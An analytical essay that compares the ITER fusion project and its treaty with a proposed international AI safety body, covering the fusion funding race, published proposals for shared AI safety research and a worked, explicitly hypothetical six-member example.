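Estimates of China's spending on fusion vary widely. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants Washington to do more on fusion, estimated that China had invested at least $6.5 billion since 2023, with 52 percent from the central government, 26 percent from regional governments and 21 percent from private investors. The public part of that estimate, which the Congressional Research Service cites, would be about twice what the Department of Energy's fusion science programme received over the same period. Press reports in 2024 put Chinese spending at about $1.5 billion a year. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's Director-General, put China's state programme at $1 billion a year in an interview with the Russian state outlet Vesti in July 2026.

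Even the lowest of these figures is more than the $806 million that Congress gave the American programme for 2026. In the summer of 2025, a single state-owned Chinese fusion company received $2.1 billion from the government and private investors, according to *The New York Times*. China is also building a large laser fusion facility like the National Ignition Facility in California, which was the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put into the fuel.

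The United States leads in private funding for fusion. Fusion companies worldwide raised $2.2 billion in 2025 and nearly $9 billion from 2021 to 2025, according to an industry survey. Several American companies have set target dates well before ITER's full operation in 2039. Commonwealth Fusion Systems wants to produce net fusion energy in 2027 and then build a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, and Google has agreed to buy electricity from it. Helion Energy has promised Microsoft power from 2028. Pacific Fusion expects to deliver commercial plants by the mid-2030s.

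These companies need investors, so they have reason to be optimistic, and fusion forecasts have a poor record. In 1971 the physicist Richard Post predicted that fusion power would be economically viable by 1990. But ITER's full operation is scheduled so late that the companies could miss their target dates by years and still finish first. If Commonwealth were ten years late, it would reach net energy in 2037, two years before ITER's full operation.

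Commonwealth's approach also shows how a company can compete with a much larger public project. ITER's designers chose superconductors that were well understood in the 1990s. Commonwealth uses newer ones that can produce much stronger magnetic fields, so it can try to confine a hot plasma in a far smaller and cheaper tokamak. If this works, ITER's members would no longer have to wait for their own machine to show whether a tokamak can produce net energy, though ITER would still be useful for studying a large burning plasma over long periods.

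Barabaschi told Vesti that Russia was preparing to build its own reactor and that private companies in India were investing in fusion start-ups. He did not give a date or cost for the reactor. He described the national programmes as different routes to the same goal, with ITER as the place where members share their experience. He has an interest in seeing it that way, since he has to keep all seven governments paying.

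### Europe enters the race from the ITER site

Europe has spent the most on ITER, and its new plans all keep the reactor at the centre. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, announced a ten-year fusion roadmap on a visit to the site on 16 November 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026), it relies on three facilities: ITER, the smaller French tokamak WEST nearby, and the Laser Mégajoule, which uses lasers to compress and heat the fuel. France hopes to have the technologies for a European pilot plant by 2035 and to double the number of students in fields such as plasma physics. Baptiste said France strongly supported ITER but also wanted national equipment.

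The European Commission published the EU's first fusion strategy on 2 December, but it had been worried about the competition for some time. When it asked for opinions on a strategy in June 2025, it pointed out that the United States, Britain, China and Japan already had national ones (European Commission, *Commission launches call for evidence to support first-ever EU-wide fusion strategy*, 2025). All of these countries except Britain are Europe's partners in ITER.

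The European Commission proposes two new facilities to get the EU to market first, a magnetic fusion pilot plant and a laser facility, and hopes to have them running by the early 2030s. Companies could use them to test whole systems before paying for a power plant. *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026) describes the facilities as complementary to ITER. In the strategy, the Commission also promises safety rules for fusion before 2030 and a full legal, industrial and financial framework by 2034, which Feore notes is not a target date for producing electricity.

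The EU has committed little money to this so far. It will put €77 million into a partnership with industry, which will match that amount. The EU's contribution is about 0.3 percent of the €25.8 billion that auditors expect Europe to spend on ITER. The two new facilities will cost far more, but the Commission expects interested member states to pay for them. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, admitted that even doubling Euratom's budget would not be enough. The Commission has also proposed money for ITER's construction and operation in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, according to Xinhua.

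Europe therefore still spends much more on ITER than on trying to beat its ITER partners. But Zaharieva told reporters that "we are here to win a global technology race", and a government that means this will eventually have to decide whether the race or the shared reactor comes first. The Fusion Industry Association welcomed the strategy but warned that public investment must "enable commercial fusion, not compete with it", according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026).

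### Will members stop sharing as fusion nears the market?

One explanation for ITER's survival is that its work is precompetitive, meaning that every reactor builder needs the results but nobody can sell them directly. To sell reactors, a company needs to know how a burning plasma behaves, but it also needs cheap magnets, walls that survive years of neutron damage, and a blanket, a layer around the plasma that makes new tritium from lithium. ITER will test only small sections of blanket and will buy its tritium. If this explanation is right, members can share ITER for decades and compete over everything else.

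Governments seem to be putting their new money into things they will not get from ITER. The 2027 US budget request would raise funding for fuel-cycle research from $56 million to $89 million, which includes design work on a facility for testing blankets. When Xinhua asked Bécoulet where China should do more, he named tritium production, high-temperature superconducting magnets, artificial intelligence and simulation.

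Members also still have something to learn from one another. The EU leads in research, China in innovation and the United States in investment, according to *Fusion energy* (2026), a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Agence Europe's *Fusion expert group calls for urgent presentation of EU strategy* reports that an EU expert group on fusion recommended stronger bilateral agreements with China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, so the group evidently still saw value in sharing.

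The pessimistic view is that members have shared so freely only because fusion power was a long way off. That helped Cold War governments to share their results, but fusion power gets closer as companies sign contracts to sell electricity from it. The language in Europe has already changed. In an open letter, the heads of European fusion companies called for "technological sovereignty" and warned against depending on non-European technology, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry leaders call for EU long-term plan*. In its strategy, the EU talks of helping new companies to "start in Europe and stay in Europe".

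The evidence so far favours the precompetitive explanation, but it is weak, because no one has sold any fusion power and members have had little to lose by sharing. Ling's *ITER unites world's scientists in quest for green, safe fusion power* quotes Barabaschi calling ITER "a point of peace and collaboration" in 2022, shortly before he took over. That description would be more impressive if it still held after one member's companies had started selling reactors to the others.

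The American cuts do not fit the pessimists' view very well either, although they appear to support it. The United States is withholding money rather than knowledge, and it cites cost and speed as its reasons, not concern that China learns too much. The race can therefore damage ITER even if nobody keeps secrets. If a private company produced a burning plasma in the early 2030s, members might keep sharing all of ITER's results but lose interest in paying for them.

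Export licences would give the earliest sign that members were becoming more secretive. Suppose the United States lets its engineers send details of the exhaust-processing system to all the other members in 2027, then refuses a similar request in 2033, after an American company has sold its first power plant. The technology would be the same, so the most likely reason for the refusal would be its new commercial value. Another sign would be a government telling its companies to leave the expert groups where American and Chinese firms now meet. A fall in the number of inventions members declare would be harder to interpret, because engineers will invent less once the design work is finished.

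The precompetitive explanation would look much stronger if members with successful companies kept paying and sharing their blanket test results. The Council's vote on extending the treaty, due by October 2036, will be weaker evidence, because a member can vote to keep the reactor running and then send no money. It would mean more if the United States paid the $703 million after its own companies had produced net energy, because it would need ITER least then.

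## Which of ITER's arrangements could work for an AI safety body?

With fairly small changes, an AI safety body could borrow ITER's free research licences, which don't cover companies' older secrets, and its clause that puts national export controls first. Members could also pay in kind, but this would not tie them together as it does at ITER, because nobody can hold up a project by withholding software that the others have already copied. ITER's rules on expulsion, unanimity and the host would need bigger changes.

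### The proposals that cite ITER

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) described four institutions that might help govern AI. One was an "AI Safety Project" like ITER and CERN. It would hire leading researchers, give them a lot of computing power and negotiate access to advanced models with the companies that develop them. Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, with more countries joining later. They were not sure it was a good idea, because it might fail to get access to the models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful.

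Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", in which countries would share the cost of a large computing cluster. One version would work only on understanding and controlling AI systems. Rivals could build trust by each contributing a little, checking that the others had done the same, and then contributing more. A country with safety concerns could hold back its next instalment. As the joint project grew, a member would find it harder to hide a project of its own of the same size.

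The last argument works only if the shared cluster takes up much of each country's computing power. ITER never took up a comparable share of its members' fusion resources, because they kept money for their own programmes. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a CERN for AI could concentrate too much power, and that there is no agreement on how to govern one.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the most radical proposal, that a single secure facility should be the only place in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released earlier in 2023, used 20 times as many. The MAGIC paper mentions ITER for two minor points, that no country could copy the reactor alone because of its cost and complexity, and that its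 control system is isolated. Neither is a precedent for a monopoly. ITER's members never agreed to give up their own fusion programmes, and they probably would not have signed a treaty that required it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also suggests a safety collaboration like ITER or CERN, but warns that it could spread dangerous technology and give leading companies a reason to do less safety research themselves. In all these proposals, ITER is mainly an example of countries sharing a large cost, and its treaty gets little attention.

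### Which topics could rivals share?

The most useful later work is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). It examines four kinds of safety work for four dangers: joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than it helps you, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a rival a chance to sabotage your systems.

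| Area | Example of joint work | Main dangers | How hard to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a hidden flaw lets a cheat pass | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments push standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster or testing software | Members use it to build stronger AI, or tamper with it | Harder |
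| Evaluations | Testing each other's models | Test methods improve the models or reveal military secrets | Harder |

Verification is easier because the tools only check claims that somebody has already made, so they need not reveal much else. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols mostly record what everybody already knows.

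Evaluations are riskier because testers have to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques that bring out its best performance also make it more useful. For example, models did much better on many tasks when people told them to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their systems.

Bucknall and colleagues examined the dangers of cooperation but not its benefits, so the topics that are easiest to cooperate on may not be the most valuable. Verification research, for instance, is useful mainly when governments have an agreement to verify, and the United States and China have none that limits how powerful their AI can become.

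*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these comparisons object that AI is software, that it changes faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead the field, and that governments do not agree on the risks as they did after Hiroshima. Most of the works concern weapons and inspections rather than fusion, but all four objections also apply to comparisons with ITER. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can show why a policy would not transfer.

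In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. China would probably see an AI safety body the same way if the body opened Chinese laboratories to inspection and left the American lead untouched.

In the other, more encouraging case, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology took close technical work and much more trust. An AI safety body should therefore start with simple tools.

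Some researchers would leave rivals out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four institutions, one of which is a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Allies could share computers and models more easily than rivals could, but they would not have the internal access needed to study Chinese systems closely.

### Where the United States and China already meet

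No official body yet brings the two countries together for joint AI safety research. Both belong to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, whose members reached a consensus on AI issues in 2026, according to the Chinese official who chaired its senior officials' meetings (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)). Both also took part, with 28 other countries, in an international scientific report on AI safety. The report, whose interim version came out in May 2024, reviews existing research rather than conducting new research.

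In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side has committed to slowing AI development.

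On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither appears to have announced the results of a November round since. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggested that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

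ITER also began with a vague statement from two leaders, but by then fusion scientists from both sides had spent years designing a reactor together. AI researchers have done some of this groundwork. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner on American AI safety papers. But most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

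### Why AI is harder to share than fusion

ITER's members want its results to be as useful as possible, and they lose little if a rival's plasma also burns better. A result in AI safety, however, can help a rival build stronger AI. For example, one common safety technique has people rate a model's answers and then trains the model to give the kind they prefer, which makes it better behaved but also more useful. Similarly, a method that kept AI agents to their instructions during long tasks would prevent accidents, but it would also make military agents more dependable.

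ITER's members could promise magnets because they would order and pay for them, but governments cannot promise the most advanced AI models, because private companies own them. According to Ho and colleagues, these companies would fear that outside researchers might copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), imitate the model by collecting its answers, or work out how the company built it.

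Members can also copy software in seconds, so a government that delivers a testing program loses its leverage at once. Russia had leverage over ITER until its magnet left St Petersburg. Computing time is a little different because the supplier has to provide it every day, but the other members can buy more elsewhere if they have the money.

ITER's members took almost six years to negotiate their treaty and bring it into force. At that pace, talks that started in December 2026 would produce a working treaty in November 2032. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million when the talks began would cost $100,000 six years later. Almost any company would then be able to afford the technology the treaty was written to govern.

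Members of an AI safety body would often want to give their results away, even to countries that had paid nothing, because an accident with one country's AI can hurt people in another. ITER's members have less reason to share, since they gain little if an outsider builds a good reactor.

### Paying in computing time, tests and people

ITER's members make most of their contributions in finished parts, for which they receive fixed credits. Members of an AI safety body could contribute computing time, tests, access to models and staff on loan. As at ITER, governments would like this because the money stays at home. Contributing computing time would also avoid a serious problem with US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because the chips could stay in America. The body's staff could run an experiment there and share the results with Chinese colleagues.

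Sharing computers and software is risky because people can use a computer for almost anything, and a contributor can plant a hidden weakness in the software. Bucknall and colleagues think members would struggle to gain a secret lead on a shared system, because the others could see what they were doing. They suggest developing verification software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. The same approach would suit programs that test AI models. Britain has already built one called Inspect, and Singapore one called Moonshot. An international group of government AI safety institutes used both in a pilot exercise.

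Test questions need more protection, because if a country hands them over, developers can train their models on them and the scores become meaningless. The country could instead keep the questions and run the test for the other members. It would then also have something to withhold, like the maker of an ITER part. But the other members would need a way to check that it reported the scores honestly.

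Companies could give researchers only as much access to their models as each project needs. Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders can develop many tests and look for weaknesses through the same kind of online access that customers have. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its weights, but they may not need the newest version, so a company could contribute an older model. However, some findings may not hold for its successors. Safety researchers could work part-time for the body and keep their jobs at AI companies, so that the companies did not lose them.

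The credits would have to work differently from ITER's, because the ITER unit of account rises with consumer prices while computing gets cheaper. Suppose a member promises 14.3 million hours on a top Nvidia chip, worth $80 million at $5.60 an hour, the 2024 cloud price that Sastry and colleagues use. If the price halves before delivery, the member would get $80 million of credit for $40 million of computing. The body should therefore value computing time at the market price on the day it uses it.

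### Free licences and protected secrets

At ITER, whoever makes an invention owns it, the other members can use it for free in public research, and companies keep most of the trade secrets they already had. This division suits AI companies well, because a developer could let researchers test its model without explaining how it trained the model. Ho and colleagues suggest publishing safety findings and licensing other commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members, to give countries a reason to join.

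But ITER's licences depend on what the user does with the invention, and an AI laboratory could use the same training method for both safety research and a weapons project without anyone outside knowing. ITER's free research licences are also irrevocable, and a published algorithm is even harder to take back.

An AI safety body should choose its topics more strictly than ITER had to. It should start a project only if every member is willing to see the likely results published. It shouldn't count on a group of rivals to keep dangerous findings secret. In Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its heavy security.

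Some results will still be unexpected. Hausenloy and colleagues describe how trying to build safer, smaller models might produce methods that make the largest ones much stronger. They propose checking all research before sharing it, even with member countries. A fixed 60-day period would allow time for this check without letting one member withhold a result indefinitely.

These rules would exclude a lot of research, probably including some of the most valuable. An allied body could take on more of it.

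### Export controls

The ITER treaty does not require any member to break its own export laws. A similar clause would let the United States and China join an AI safety body without loosening their export controls, and neither seems likely to sign without one.

The clause does ITER fairly little harm, because members get the scientific results even when a government holds back details of how to make a part. In AI, export controls cover the most important equipment. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States restricts chip exports explicitly to protect its lead. A government that wanted to stop cooperating could also add a testing program or a kind of remote access to its export control list without breaking the treaty.

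Members could reduce this risk by attaching to the treaty a list of topics, software and kinds of computing access that have standing permission. A government could still remove an item, but it would have to give six months' notice and let current experiments finish. The EU's exemption for ITER works similarly, but EU ministers chose to grant it. No treaty can guarantee that a parliament will honour such a promise during a war.

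### No expulsion

ITER's members pay for decades before they get most of the benefit, so they need to know that the others cannot expel them. An AI safety body would publish results every few months. A member expelled after five years would already have five years of findings, so it would need less protection from expulsion.

Cheating would also be more tempting in an AI safety body than in ITER, because someone who copies a model's weights has the model, while someone who steals drawings of an ITER magnet still has to build it. The other members would need to be able to cut off a government that steals weights or plants a flaw in shared software, and ITER has no rule that allows this.

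If a majority could expel members for any reason, China would expect to lose its seat in the first crisis over Taiwan and might never join. The treaty should therefore allow suspension for theft or sabotage within the project, but not for wars or trade disputes. The other members could suspend the offender's access to shared computers and models, but it would keep its seat and its access to all published results.

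Proving theft would be difficult. The accused government would deny it, and the accuser might not want to reveal how its spies found out. The members could agree in advance on a team of technical investigators, who would rely on the shared computers' activity logs. Some thefts would still go unpunished, which is another reason to keep the newest models out.

This arrangement would protect the membership of a government that had started a war, and Ukraine's objections to Russia's place in ITER would also apply. But the case for keeping such a government as a member is stronger in AI safety than in fusion, because its AI systems could cause accidents abroad even if it were expelled.

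### Unanimity

All of ITER's members must agree on the total budget, new members and changes to the treaty. Governments as powerful as the United States and China would probably insist on the same rule in an AI safety body, since neither would let the other's allies decide what it must pay.

If an AI safety body took as long to decide on a project as the ITER Council has taken to decide on its new baselines, the models the project was meant for would often be out of use by the time it was approved.

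The members could keep unanimity for the treaty, new members, the budget ceiling and the list of approved topics, and choose individual projects by majority vote. If they could not agree on a budget, the previous year's would continue. The treaty should last about five years instead of ITER's 35, because nobody can foresee what AI safety research will need in the 2040s. Frequent renewals would give members more chances to block, so members that want to continue should be free to do so without the rest.

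### A host that pays most

Europe, ITER's host, pays nearly half of the construction cost but cannot finish the reactor alone, so it has a strong reason to keep the other members happy. A host that pays for almost everything has less reason to do so, as Germany showed at FAIR.

The United States is the obvious host for an AI safety body because many of the leading companies are based there. But it could do most of the research without the other members, which would put it in Germany's position rather than Europe's. Chinese researchers would also need American visas and have to work under American law.

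Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral place such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both countries. Singapore is unlikely to pay nearly half of a large budget, so the host could not also be the main funder. The headquarters could be small, with the computers kept in members' own data centres. A limit on the largest share of the budget would keep any one country from dominating. But no government would have as much to lose as Europe does at ITER, so none would work as hard to save the body in a crisis.

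### An example with six members

Suppose the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan and Singapore set up an AI safety body in Singapore. It spends $500 million a year, and members pay a fifth of that in cash.

| Member | Computing time | Model access | Tests and offices | Staff | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 150 |
| China | 80 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 150 |
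| EU | 44 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Japan | 24 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 40 |
| Singapore | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| All members | 228 | 50 | 54 | 68 | 100 | 500 |

(Millions of dollars a year. All figures are invented for the example.)

At $400,000 a person, the staff contributions would provide 170 researchers and engineers. At 2024 cloud prices, the computing time would cover about two training runs the size of GPT-4's. The body could run many experiments but not build a leading model, which should make it less threatening to companies and governments.

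The members start at a tenth of this size, in line with Sastry and colleagues' step-by-step approach. The United States risks only $15 million in the first year. If China delivers its share, both countries contribute more the next year.

Each member has one vote for every percent of the cost it pays, so the United States and China have 30 each. Choosing a project takes 65 of the 100 votes, from at least four members. Either country can block a project with one ally, but not alone, so a project that China opposed would need the support of all five other members, including Singapore.

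The first project is a program that measures how much computing power a training run uses. American and Chinese engineers write it in public, and each country installs it in one of its own data centres. The members share the code, any flaws that outsiders find and the total for each run. They withhold their chip designs, their security arrangements and the model itself. If a company declares 10 million chip-hours and the program counts 13 million, everybody learns that the company left 3 million undeclared, but not what it was training.

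The second project studies software that supervises AI agents. The team finds a training method that halves the agents' dangerous mistakes but also makes them 10% better at programming. During the 60-day check, the United States asks the other members not to publish it. Publication requires 65 votes, so the United States can block it if one other member agrees. If none does, the method is published, and Chinese companies can use it the next day. The United States would have to accept that risk when it joined, and it might not be willing to.

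In the third year China attacks a neighbour, and the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan impose sanctions. If these governments have exempted the approved list by name, work on the measuring program continues and Chinese staff stay in Singapore. China keeps its seat and its 30 votes, but new secondments stop and the other members send no more experiments to Chinese data centres.

If there is no exemption, the body could lose China's entire contribution. The other five members would then have to pay 43 percent more or cut the programme to $350 million. Either would be damaging, but the rest of the work could continue. Replacing $80 million of computing time would cost about $80 million, whereas the missing ITER magnet in the earlier example caused a total loss of 15 times its own value.

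An AI safety body could therefore survive losing a member more easily than ITER could. For the same reason, its members would have less incentive to keep one another in. Ministers deciding whether to break with China would know that they could do so by paying more or accepting a smaller programme. FAIR's shareholders faced a similar choice over Russia and broke with it.

Only China and the United States can grant access to their own data centres and unpublished models, so money cannot replace that access. If each government came to rely on readings from the other's data centres, a break would leave both knowing less about their main rival. This reliance would be the closest equivalent to ITER's magnets. Governments would probably be slow to allow such access, however, and a government has less to withhold when its companies publish their models' weights. But the measuring program that would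 produce the readings falls under verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues judged easiest for rivals to share.
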